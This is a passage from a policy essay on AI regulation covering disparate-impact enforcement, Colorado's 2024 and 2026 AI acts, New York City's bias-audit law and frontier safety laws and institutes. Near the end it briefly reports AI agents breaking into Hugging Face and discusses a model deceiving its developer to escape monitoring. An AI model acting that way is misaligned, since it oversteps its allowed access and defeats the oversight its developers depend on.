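Until 2025 the EEOC could have brought a case like Mobley's itself. In April of that year President Trump issued an order, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*, that directed federal agencies to deprioritise enforcement of disparate-impact liability and to review pending cases and existing settlements that relied on it. He argued in the order that employers who fear liability for unequal results will choose people by race or sex to avoid it, which is itself discrimination.

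Civil rights organisations, including the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, opposed the order, arguing that disparate impact is often the only way to challenge discrimination that nobody admitted or wrote down. This objection is especially strong for algorithms, because a vendor can truthfully say that its model does not use race as an input even when the model relies on a postcode or college that is closely correlated with race.

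Job applicants can still sue over disparate impact because a president can't repeal the 1991 amendment to Title VII by executive order. But in September 2025 the EEOC moved to close pending charges that rested only on disparate impact. An applicant with such a charge can no longer count on the agency to investigate for free or issue subpoenas, and has to look for a lawyer right away. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed in November 2025 to remove disparate impact from its main regulation against credit discrimination.

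Trump's next order on the subject, Executive Order 14365 of December 2025, created an AI Litigation Task Force in the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. It also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose laws the administration considers onerous. The order singled out Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination as a law that might force AI models to produce false results.

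The order repeats this idea in its instruction to the Federal Trade Commission to explain when a state law that makes companies alter "truthful outputs" conflicts with the federal ban on deceptive practices. The commission published a proposed statement on preemption in July 2026.

Suppose a model accurately predicts who will stay in a job, and a state makes the vendor adjust the scores to narrow a gap between groups. Under the order's theory, the state has forced the vendor to deceive the employer. The theory is weak partly because disparate-impact law already provides a defence for accurate, job-related tools, and partly because many outputs, such as a ranking of candidates by "fit", are hard to call true or false. A policy statement also doesn't bind the courts, so a judge would still have to decide whether federal law displaces the state's. But a vendor might follow the commission's reading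 in the meantime, and a state attorney general has to weigh the cost of litigating against that reading.

### Colorado's duty of care

Colorado tried to impose duties that would apply before anyone complained. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) would have required developers and deployers to use reasonable care to protect people from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. The act covered any AI system that was a "substantial factor" in a consequential decision, meaning that it assisted the decision and could alter the outcome.

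A developer would have had to tell its customers what kinds of data the system was trained on, what its limits were and how the developer had tested it for discrimination. A deployer would have had to run a risk management programme and complete an impact assessment at least once a year, and again within 90 days of any substantial modification. The assessment would have had to analyse whether the system posed a risk of discrimination and what the deployer had done about it. Anyone who found that a system had discriminated would have had 90 days to tell the attorney general.

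Companies that followed these steps would have been presumed to have used reasonable care. Only the attorney general could enforce the act. The attorney general could also demand the assessments, but they would be exempt from disclosure under the state's open records law.

Governor Jared Polis signed the bill in May 2024 "with reservations". According to DLA Piper (2024), he complained that anti-discrimination laws usually prohibit discriminatory conduct, whereas this bill regulated the results of AI systems "regardless of intent". He was only partly right, because federal law had prohibited some unintended effects since *Griggs*. The bill was new in requiring companies to look for such effects before anyone sued.

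The Colorado Technology Association, which represents more than 300 companies, also objected that the act's definition of AI could cover almost any software. It expected people to appeal any decision they disliked, because they could not know whether discrimination had caused it, The Colorado Sun (2024) reported. Consumer Reports, a consumer organisation, welcomed the act as the country's first comprehensive AI bias law and called on legislators to strengthen it before it took effect.

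Legislators failed to agree on changes over the next two years. By August 2025, Polis was concerned about the cost to state and local governments as well as to businesses, and he called a special session, according to Akin Gump's *Colorado Postpones Implementation of Colorado AI Act, SB 24-205* (2025). After six days, the Democratic majority gave up on a compromise and postponed the starting date from February to 30 June 2026, according to The Colorado Sun (2025). In the autumn, Polis convened a working group to draft a replacement.

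### The xAI suit and the replacement

On 9 April 2026, less than three months before the new date, Elon Musk's AI company xAI sued to block the act. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* lists four constitutional arguments: that the act compelled speech, burdened commerce between states, was too vague, and violated the guarantee of equal protection.

The Justice Department asked to join xAI's challenge on 24 April, its first intervention against a state AI law, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). Relying on equal protection alone, it objected that companies had to prevent unintentional disparities by race and sex, and that the act exempted some discrimination meant to advance diversity. The 2024 act's definition of algorithmic discrimination did exclude using a system to widen an applicant pool in order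 to increase diversity or redress past discrimination.

Three days later the court, at the request of all sides, paused enforcement. A replacement bill reached the legislature on 1 May. The Senate passed it by 34 votes to 1 and the House by 57 to 6, and Polis signed it on 14 May, as recorded in the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). The suit probably added pressure, but the federal government was not solely responsible for the result. The governor's working group had been meeting since the autumn, and the legislature adopted its framework largely intact, according to National Law Review's *Colorado's New AI Act Targets Automated Decision-Making for Consequential Decisions* (2026).

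The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) applies to decisions made on or after 1 January 2027. It drops the duty of care and gives people rights over individual decisions instead.

| | 2024 act (never took effect) | 2026 act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main duty | Reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination | Notice, explanation, correction and human review |
| Systems covered | Those that assist a decision and could alter its outcome | Those whose output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome |
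| Checks on the system | Risk programme and yearly impact assessment | None required |
| If a company finds discrimination | Report to the attorney general within 90 days | No duty to report |
| After an adverse decision | Reasons, correction of data, and an appeal to a human where technically feasible | Explanation within 30 days, correction of data, and human review where commercially reasonable |
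| Enforcement | Attorney general only | Attorney general only, usually after 60 days to fix the problem (until 2030) |

A human reviewer must have training, authority to override the decision and access to the main factors behind the output, and must not simply default to that output. Interim rules from October 2026 would require a company to acknowledge a request for review within 10 days and finish the review within 45, according to Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026).

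Suppose a hiring tool ranks a 58-year-old accountant in Denver near the bottom of the applicants because of a two-year gap in her employment. Under the 2026 act, she learns that software played a part, and she can have the gap corrected if it is a mistake. If the gap is real, she can ask for a person to reconsider, but she can't demand a different score, because the right to correction excludes scores and predictions. She won't find out whether the tool ranks most applicants over 50 low. Under the 2024 act, the employer would have had to check for such patterns every year.

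The strongest objection to the replacement is that notice and review can catch errors about one person, but discrimination often shows only in the results for hundreds of people, which no single applicant can see. But the 2024 act left companies to assess themselves, the public couldn't read the assessments, and nobody knows how much discrimination the companies would have found.

The 2026 act goes further in some respects. It confirms that developers as well as deployers can be liable under Colorado's existing anti-discrimination laws, and divides liability between them according to their share of the fault. This settles for Colorado part of the dispute that Mobley's lawyers are still litigating in California. But a developer is liable only if the customer used the tool as the developer intended or advertised. The act also voids contract terms that would shift the cost of a company's own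 discrimination onto its business partner, and rules out the use of an automated tool as a defence.

The case for narrowing is that these rights cost less to provide and give people something they can use. In the Colorado Senate Democrats' *Senate Approves Legislation to Establish Colorado’s Regulatory Framework on Automated Decision-Making Technology*, Senator James Coleman, a sponsor, called the bill reasonable for businesses to comply with. Businesses still object to the attorney general's draft rules. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations. Crenshaw also complained that the attorney general hadn't estimated compliance costs, and that a promise to focus on "egregious and intentional violations"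 wouldn't bind future enforcement.

The request for more time is reasonable if the final rules appear only weeks before the deadline. But the attorney general may not be able to enforce the act in January anyway. The court's order also covers replacement legislation, and xAI has 28 days after the final rules to ask for an injunction. Violations that occur up to 14 days after the judge rules on that request cannot be investigated or penalized, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction*. The replacement may also have removed much of what the federal case challenges, since it contains neither the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination nor the exemption for diversity.

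Fines can reach $20,000 per violation, according to National Law Review's *Colorado’s SB 26-189* (2026), but finding violations takes staff, who will also be scarce. For the first year, the legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190, assuming the act would need two-fifths of one full-time employee.

### Other states and the European Union

Most prominent state AI laws now cover either frontier models or specific products such as chatbots and deepfakes. Colorado's law fits neither group, according to National Law Review's *Colorado’s Revamped AI Law Charts a New Course*. Most states that address automated hiring have extended their existing civil rights laws to cover it.

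Since January 2026, the amended Illinois Human Rights Act has barred employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating against a protected group, and from using postcodes as a proxy for one. Employers must also tell workers and applicants that they use AI in employment decisions. Because the rule is part of an ordinary civil rights statute, a rejected applicant can file a complaint and eventually sue. Colorado's 2026 act doesn't allow this for its own requirements.

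California's civil rights regulator took a similar approach in October 2025, with regulations that apply existing employment law to automated systems. Employers must keep the relevant data for four years, which partly solves the problem of missing records. A court can also consider whether the employer tested the tool for bias. New York City goes further and requires regular bias audits of hiring tools.

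Connecticut's SB 5 has barred employers since October 2026 from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims. Colorado enacted nearly the same rule in May, to apply from January 2027. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, therefore seems to overstate the difference by calling Connecticut's provision the strictest on employer liability in any state. The defence was already doubtful under ordinary civil rights law.

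The European Union regulates AI systems before anyone uses them to make decisions about people. Its AI Act classes systems for hiring, education, credit scoring, some insurance and public benefits as high-risk. Before selling such a system, a provider must manage its risks, examine the training data for bias, write technical documentation and design the system so that people can oversee it. Organisations that use it must assign trained people to oversee it and keep logs. Breaches can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company, even if nobody proves that the system harmed them. Akin Gump noted that Colorado's 2024 act borrowed partly from this model.

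Europe has been slow to apply the model, too. The high-risk requirements were due to take effect in August 2026, but the technical standards were late and companies complained about the cost. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, and the following spring the Parliament and the member states backed 2 December 2027 as the new date for uses such as hiring and credit.

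## Bias audits: what they measure and what the audit laws have achieved

In July 2023, while Europe was still waiting for its technical standards, New York City began requiring employers to have some hiring tools tested for bias. Bias audits look for patterns that no single applicant can see. New York's experience is the best evidence so far of what happens when a government requires such audits.

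### From a list of applicants to a ratio

In the form New York uses, a bias audit has four steps:

1. The auditor chooses the decision to examine, such as which applicants the tool advances to an interview.
2. The employer or the software vendor supplies the outcome for each applicant, along with the applicant's sex and race.
3. The auditor works out each group's selection rate, meaning the share of its members who advanced, and divides it by the rate of the most selected group. The result is the impact ratio.
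4. The employer publishes a summary.

Suppose 200 men and 200 women apply, and the tool advances 60 of the men and 42 of the women. The selection rates are 30% for men and 21% for women. The men's impact ratio is 1, and the women's is 0.21 divided by 0.30, or 0.70.

Federal enforcement agencies have generally treated a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of disparate impact, a standard known as the four-fifths rule. The women's ratio in the example is too low, and six more women would have had to advance to reach 0.8. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) notes that the EEOC itself has called the rule "merely a rule of thumb". The ratio alone can't prove discrimination or rule it out, but employers and vendors aim for at least 0.8 because anything less could help a plaintiff. In 2025 the EEOC removed its guidance on AI and employment discrimination, according to Legal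 500's *State And Local Laws Protecting Workers In The Age Of AI* (2026). Auditors still use the rule, though, and *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (2026) lists it among the established measures.

Many tools give each applicant a score and leave the employer to set the cut-off. For these tools, New York's rules compare the share of each group that scored above the median, which can hide a gap at the employer's cut-off. Suppose 52 of 100 men and 48 of 100 women score above the median, for a ratio of 0.92. If the employer interviews only the top 20 scorers, of whom 14 are men and 6 are women, the ratio falls to 0.43. For this reason, Gerchick and colleagues want auditors to report disparities across the whole range of scores.

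### What the ratio leaves out

The ratio does not reflect sample size. With 200 people in each group, a gap as large as the one in the first example would arise by chance about 4% of the time if the tool treated the sexes alike. With 20 in each group, 6 successful men and 4 successful women would give a ratio of 0.67, but one more successful woman would raise it to 0.83. With 20,000 in each group, if the tool advances 30% of the men and 25% of the women, the ratio is also an acceptable 0.83, but 1,000 fewer women than men advance, and the gap is almost certainly not due to chance.

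Missing data can matter even more. Suppose another 100 people applied in the first example without stating their sex. If all 100 were women and the tool rejected them, the women's selection rate would be 42 out of 300, or 14%, and their ratio would be 0.47. If all 100 were women and the tool advanced them, the women's rate would be 47%, well above the men's. Neither extreme is likely, but an audit that drops these 100 people reports 0.70 without showing the uncertainty.

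A tool can also look acceptable for women and for Black applicants while doing badly by Black women, as in these invented figures:

| Group | Applied | Advanced | Impact ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| White men | 100 | 35 | 0.88 |
| White women | 100 | 40 | 1.00 |
| Black men | 100 | 40 | 1.00 |
| Black women | 100 | 28 | 0.70 |

Women have a ratio of 0.91 when applicants are compared by sex alone, and Black applicants have the same ratio when they are compared by race alone. New York requires ratios for sex and race combined, so an audit there should catch a disparity that the separate ratios don't show. It doesn't require figures on age or disability, so an audit could meet every requirement and still not help the older applicants suing Workday.

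The ratio also doesn't show whether the tool picks good staff. A lottery would score close to 1 with enough applicants. A tool with a ratio of 0.70 might still be lawful if the employer could justify it as job-related. An audit leaves out people who never applied, so an employer that advertised mainly to men could report an excellent ratio for the few women who applied.

### A law without a passing score

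Local Law 144, which New York's city council passed in 2021, bars employers from using a covered tool in hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that it uses the tool. The notice must explain how to ask for an alternative process, but the employer does not have to grant one unless another law, such as disability law, requires it. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

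The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer whose audit shows a ratio of 0.3 can publish it and go on using the tool. The city's official guidance confirms that employers don't have to act on the result, according to National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use*. The council expected publicity to reduce bias, because applicants would avoid employers with bad results and employers would demand fairer software from vendors.

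Employers also decide for themselves whether the law covers them. It applies to tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion, which the city's rules define as relying on the output alone, giving it more weight than any other criterion, or using it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way. A firm that interviews whoever a CV-ranking program puts first needs an audit, but a firm that buys the same program and tells its recruiters to give the ranking no more weight than experience does not. An applicant to the second firm has no formal way to challenge its decision that the law doesn't apply.

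The narrow definition was controversial from the start. In *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) read the 46 public comments from the final round of rule-making. Civil society groups often asked the city to delete "substantially assist", arguing that employers would use the phrase to exempt themselves. Industry commenters wanted to keep it, and the city kept it. Some interviewees, who knew how the law had been drafted, blamed lobbying by vendors and large employers.

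### What employers published

In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) tested whether a job seeker could find the audits. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell students searched the websites of 391 employers for up to 30 minutes each. The researchers checked what the students found, wrote to the employers for corrections, and counted 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had posted an audit.

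An employer with no audit might not use such a tool, might have decided that its tool wasn't covered, or might be ignoring the law. Outsiders can't tell which, so Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance" and don't conclude that 95% of employers were breaking the law. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' letters, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. The sample came mostly from employers that hire Cornell graduates, and practice may differ in warehouses or shops.

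Only 9 of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8, the threshold for the four-fifths rule. However, auditors told Groves and colleagues that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fail that rule, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. The law gives employers a reason to withhold audits, because the most the city could fine an employer for one continuing violation is $547,500 a year, while a published ratio of 0.6 could be evidence in a much larger lawsuit. The EEOC's retreat has reduced the federal risk, but in December 2025 New York State wrote disparate impact expressly into its own human rights law.

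Gerchick and colleagues, two of whom work for the American Civil Liberties Union, made a more thorough search. By November 2024 they had found 44 reports containing 116 audits, and 53% of those audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. This seems to contradict the earlier study because the two teams counted different things. An audit that covers two sexes, seven racial groups and every combination of them can contain 23 ratios, and only one has to be low for the audit to count towards the 53%. Some low ratios will be due to chance in small groups. In 41% of the sets of results with a low ratio, a non-white group had fared much worse than a white one, while the rest showed no clear trend.

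The quality of the audits is a bigger worry than the ratios they report. In 83% of the audits, race or sex was missing for some applicants, and in several it was missing for most. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how low each ratio could go if all the applicants with missing data belonged to the group in question and the tool had rejected them. Under that harsh assumption, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. The figure fell to 28% when they assumed instead that these applicants resembled the others in race and sex.

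Some results may not measure the tool's bias at all. Employers that lack enough data of their own may use test data, and 16% of the reports used it. In one audit, a random number generator produced the applicants' scores. Employers may also pool their data with other customers of the same vendor, so a company can post an audit that includes hardly any data from its own applicants. NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) lets auditors leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. This is statistically reasonable, but Wright and colleagues found that it removed a fifth of the ratios, most of them for Indigenous groups.

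### Who audits, who pays and who gets the data

The employer hires and pays the auditor, which the rules allow, and the auditor needs no licence or qualification. According to JD Supra's *NYC Publishes Final Rule for AEDT Law and Identifies New Enforcement Date*, an independent auditor can't have helped to build, distribute or use the tool, work for the employer, or have a direct financial interest in the tool's use.

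Groves and colleagues interviewed 17 people who worked in or around the new bias-audit business between July 2023 and January 2024. Many had audited companies they already had a relationship with. Some also sold clients advice on fixing problems an audit might find, and two said this paid better than the audits. Others thought that an auditor who gives advice is no longer independent. American law bans financial auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit. Interviewees also described early bias audits that employers had done in-house, on the grounds that another department counted as independent.

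Getting the data was often the hardest part of an audit. The law puts its duties on the employer, but the vendor usually holds the records and has no obligation to hand them over. One auditor said they had to be "kind of aggressive" with a vendor to get them. Others ran into non-disclosure agreements. When demographic data were missing, some auditors guessed race or sex from names, which the rules forbid, and one client assumed that half its applicants were women. One interviewee said an auditor acting in bad faith could also "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results".

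Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, trace much of this to the city's rules, which let the auditor decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Auditors in general, not just in the United States, struggle with restricted data and disputes over who counts as a legitimate auditor, according to *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025). The European Union has also required yearly independent audits since 2024, but of online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million users.

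### How the city enforced it

The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law mainly by responding to complaints. Applicants have little reason to complain if they don't know that a tool screened them, and they can't sue under the law themselves. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and called its enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, and operators misdirected 75% of them. The department had found one problem in the published audits of 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits.

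This is the most damaging evidence about officials, because the 32 audits were public and staff could read them without a complaint or a subpoena. Staff also hadn't used the department's own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

The department agreed to most of the recommendations, including interviews and demonstrations of tools where appropriate. In *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, Timko and Schmidt, writing for DCI Consulting, advise employers to prepare for stronger enforcement. DCI carried out the audits in a fifth of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected, and it would gain business if employers took the advice. But there are independent reasons to expect stronger enforcement. Mayor Zohran Mamdani has given the department more money, staff and technical expertise. Its new commissioner, Sam Levine, came from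 the Federal Trade Commission and has made algorithmic decisions an early priority, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This In New York City* (2026).

### California's register of auditors

California's AB 1405, which became law in September 2026, requires a state agency to set up a public register of AI auditors by January 2029. From then on, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. Auditors must sign and date a statement that they followed the law's requirements. They can't negotiate for a job with a client while auditing it, or take on an audit if a financial or business relationship would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. Anyone can report misconduct, and the agency can remove an auditor from the register or refer the case to the attorney general, according to the legislative digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026).

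In New York, such rules would probably have stopped the in-house audits and made some of the consulting arrangements risky. But they are weaker than the original 2025 proposal, which barred auditors from auditing anyone who had employed them in the previous 12 months and from taking a job with a client for 12 months afterwards. The final act replaces both bans with the more general test, which the agency will have to interpret. Licensed accountants can be exempt from some of the requirements, but they answer to their own professional board.

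The register does not solve New York's other problems. The client still pays the auditor, and the digest mentions no right for auditors to get data from a vendor. The act also regulates audits but does not require companies to have them. California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) describes an earlier version as setting minimum standards for audits under other state statutes, so the act's effect depends on how many audits those statutes require. The agency expected a 2025 version to cost between $5 million and $10 million a year, according to California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025). Colorado gave its attorney general's department less than 1% of that amount to enforce its new law in the first year.

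### Bad drafting or a bad idea?

Defenders of New York's law say somebody had to go first. One of the people Groves and colleagues interviewed, who prepares companies for audits, compared the law to a first pancake: "without the first pancake, none of the other pancakes would be better." Most of the auditors they interviewed liked the law's aim but thought the law didn't work well.

Many of the faults could be fixed. Wright and colleagues would cover any system that turns applicants' data into a simple score or ranking, however the employer says it uses the result. They would also put all audits in one public archive and set a minimum ratio. Gerchick and colleagues would make employers register an audit before they use a tool, and make auditors report how much the missing data could change the results. Groves and colleagues suggest putting duties on vendors, though a city can hardly do this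 when most vendors are based elsewhere. Even Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), who write for an auditing company, want other places to avoid the law's problems with data, demographic coverage and metrics (*What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*).

Sceptics argue that audits mainly give officials and companies something to point to. Hilke Schellmann, a journalism professor who wrote a book on hiring algorithms, told the human resources association SHRM that the law was "absolutely toothless". Companies have used audits as advertising. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured that no biases influenced its screening, but the public version of the audit didn't give the number of applicants in each group. One auditor issued "pass" verdicts on tools for which most of the demographic data were missing, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published case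 of that auditor failing anyone.

Bad drafting explains the missing audits well, because an employer that can exempt itself, and that risks a lawsuit by publishing, will often publish nothing. It explains the enforcement record less well, since better definitions wouldn't have made the city's staff review the 32 documents more carefully. Some of the measurement problems would also remain under a better-drafted law, because applicants can still decline to state their race and ratios for small groups will still be unstable. Requiring a minimum ratio before there is proper access to data and supervision of auditors might even make matters worse, because it would give employers a stronger reason to look for an auditor willing to select data that produces a passing result.

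The law has had some effect. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York, and auditors said that some clients had, for the first time, written down how their systems worked. But giving up a tool reduces discrimination only if the recruiters who replace it are less biased, and the law doesn't require any figures on those recruiters.

One argument for putting present harm first was that people can check whether the remedies work. More than three years after New York's law took effect, people still can't check whether it has worked. To do so, the city would have needed selection rates from before July 2023, and from human recruiters as well as software.

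## How catastrophic risk entered law and government offices

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, less than four months after New York began enforcing its audit law. The order created the first federal requirement for companies to report on their most powerful AI models. It covered both everyday algorithmic harm and catastrophic risk, but gave officials different tools for each.

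Biden used the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War, to make developers of the largest models report to the government. They had to disclose when they trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, how they protected it from theft and how it performed in safety tests. The threshold was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Biden mostly told agencies to use powers they already had to address discrimination. The Justice Department was to coordinate civil rights enforcement on automated systems, and the Labor Department was to advise federal contractors on hiring software.

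Offices that had existed for decades could take on the civil rights work, but no civilian office had the job of finding out whether a commercial model could help someone make a weapon. So the Commerce Department created the US AI Safety Institute to do this, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

President Trump revoked the order within hours of returning to office in January 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025). Developers no longer had to report, but the institute survived, and the 10^26 threshold later reappeared in California's law and in bills before Congress. The order's civil rights instructions had much less lasting effect. By the end of April, Trump had told the same agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority.

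### The safety institutes change their names

The two agendas had competed inside the American institute from the start. In *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable*, Oduro (2025), a policy manager at the research organisation Data & Society, describes the first workshop NIST held for the institute, in November 2023. Oduro asked for every working group to deal with bias and discrimination, because they come up in all kinds of model testing. NIST didn't take up the request, and a proposed working group called "Society and Technology" became "Safety & Security". This account comes from one participant, who wanted more work on bias. But Oduro also writes that bias often got too little attention under Biden, which suggests that the institute's focus was narrowing before Trump took office.

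AI risk experts fared better. In April 2024 the commerce secretary made Paul Christiano the institute's head of AI safety. Christiano, one of the best-known researchers on loss of control, had founded the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that studies how to make advanced AI do what its makers intend. In his new job, though, he would oversee tests of models for national security concerns, according to *Gina Raimondo Unveils New US AI Safety Institute Leaders* (Cooper, 2024).

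Britain renamed its institute first, in February 2025, when the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, changed the AI Safety Institute's name to the AI Security Institute. The original plans for the institute included research on AI's effects on society as well as on dangerous capabilities. The government now announced that the institute would concentrate on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. British discrimination law did not change, and the Equality and Human Rights Commission still enforces it, but the commission has no comparable staff of AI researchers.

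The US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. Its main job stayed more or less the same, according to FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute*. Its new instructions were to focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The instructions did not mention discrimination or loss of control.

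The word "bias" returned to federal AI policy under Trump, but it now referred to the political slant of a model's answers, whereas Biden's order had used it mainly for unequal treatment of groups of people. Capacity Media's *Trump overhauls Biden-era AI Safety Institute to create new 'Innovation Centre'*, citing *Wired*, reported that staff at the institute had been told to prioritize reducing "ideological bias". In July 2025 Trump signed an order against federal use of AI models with ideological biases or social agendas, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026).

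In 2026 officials became much more worried about frontier models, but CAISI lost influence. In April the White House removed its new director, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days. In May the centre announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, often on versions of models with reduced or no safeguards, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reported that administration officials told the centre in June to stop publishing its assessments. The centre seems to have tested one of the two Anthropic models that the government restricted that month, but Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* found little sign that the results affected the decision.

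The centre gets $10 million a year. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* puts that at about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, while Transformer puts it at a sixth. According to the Commerce Department, Trump ordered the executive branch in September to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". CAISI is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. In November it still had no permanent leader, and its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

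### Europe regulates both, but frontier models came first

The European Union's AI Act covers both hiring software and frontier models, with separate duties for each. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The developer of such a model must notify the European Commission, test the model (including by trying to make it misbehave), reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

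The act defines systemic risk broadly enough to include large-scale harm to fundamental rights, so widespread discrimination could in principle count. In practice, most large developers follow a code of practice that the Commission published in July 2025. Signatories must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories only have to consider whether risks to fundamental rights are serious enough to include.

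The EU's timetable also put frontier models first. Their developers' duties began in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026, sixteen months before the postponed rules for hiring and credit systems apply. The postponement was for practical reasons, so it doesn't show that the EU considered catastrophic risk more important than everyday harm.

### What a frontier safety law requires

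California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, puts its main duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. Such a developer must:

1. publish a safety framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, and then follow it;
2. publish a report with each new frontier model, including the results of its risk assessments;
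3. report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger;
4. regularly send that office a summary of the risks from models it uses internally, which the public may never see.

The law also protects employees who warn about catastrophic risk. Fines can reach $1 million per violation.

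Like New York City's audit law, SB 53 sets no passing score. Each developer decides what level of danger is acceptable and writes that into its own framework, but the law then requires it to keep the promises it made there. Developers also can't exempt themselves as easily as New York employers can, because SB 53's coverage depends on computing power and revenue, which outsiders can check.

California's definition of a critical safety incident, which developers must report, includes loss of control only if it causes death or injury. Nobody was hurt when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, so that part of the definition would not have covered the breach. Another part covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Whether that part applied would depend on exactly how the agents behaved.

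New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The legislature amended it to follow California's law closely, but the act gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident and creates an oversight office within the state's financial regulator. Illinois's SB 315 is the third law of this kind.

California went further in September 2026 with SB 813, which requires a state agency to designate, by January 2028, "independent verification organizations" to assess the risks of new frontier models (LaCasse, 2026, *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*). Unlike the vetoed SB 1047, it does not require developers to build a way to shut their models down.

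### Who has the duties and who can sue

Frontier safety laws differ from discrimination statutes in almost every respect that matters to an enforcement lawyer.

| | Federal employment discrimination statutes | California's SB 53 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who has duties | Most employers, and perhaps their software suppliers | A few of the largest AI developers |
| What breaks the law | Unlawful treatment of, or effect on, a protected group | Failing to publish, report, tell the truth or follow one's own framework |
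| Must someone have been harmed? | Yes, in practice | No |
| Who can sue | The person harmed, or a federal agency | The state attorney general, or an employee whom the company punished for a warning |

Derek Mobley could sue Workday without waiting for an official to act. Someone injured in an AI-assisted attack couldn't sue under SB 53, but could still sue for negligence. The Tumbler Ridge families are already suing OpenAI without a frontier AI statute. If California's attorney general decides not to act on a weak safety framework, nobody else can enforce SB 53's framework requirement.

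Under SB 53, a company that fails to publish a required report has broken the law, so officials don't have to wait until someone is harmed. A state lawyer can prove the violation without proving anything about the probability of a pandemic.

The law can therefore make a developer describe its precautions honestly, but it gives no official the power to decide that they are too weak.

### The FRONTIER Act

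Congress took up the subject in earnest in June 2026, when Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft. It would have made the largest developers publish safety plans and hire licensed auditors. It would also have given CAISI $300 million over three years and, for the same period, barred states from regulating how companies build models, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The two sponsors then divided up the draft and introduced its safety rules on 23 July as the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925.

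The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines catastrophic risk in nearly the same way as California does. It groups developers by size, and each group has all the duties of the smaller groups plus additional ones.

| Developer | Revenue and AI spending over three years | Main duties |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Frontier | No minimum, but has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations | A public report on each new model; incident reports within 72 hours |
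| Large | More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending | A published safety framework; a yearly outside audit; risk summaries, normally every three months |
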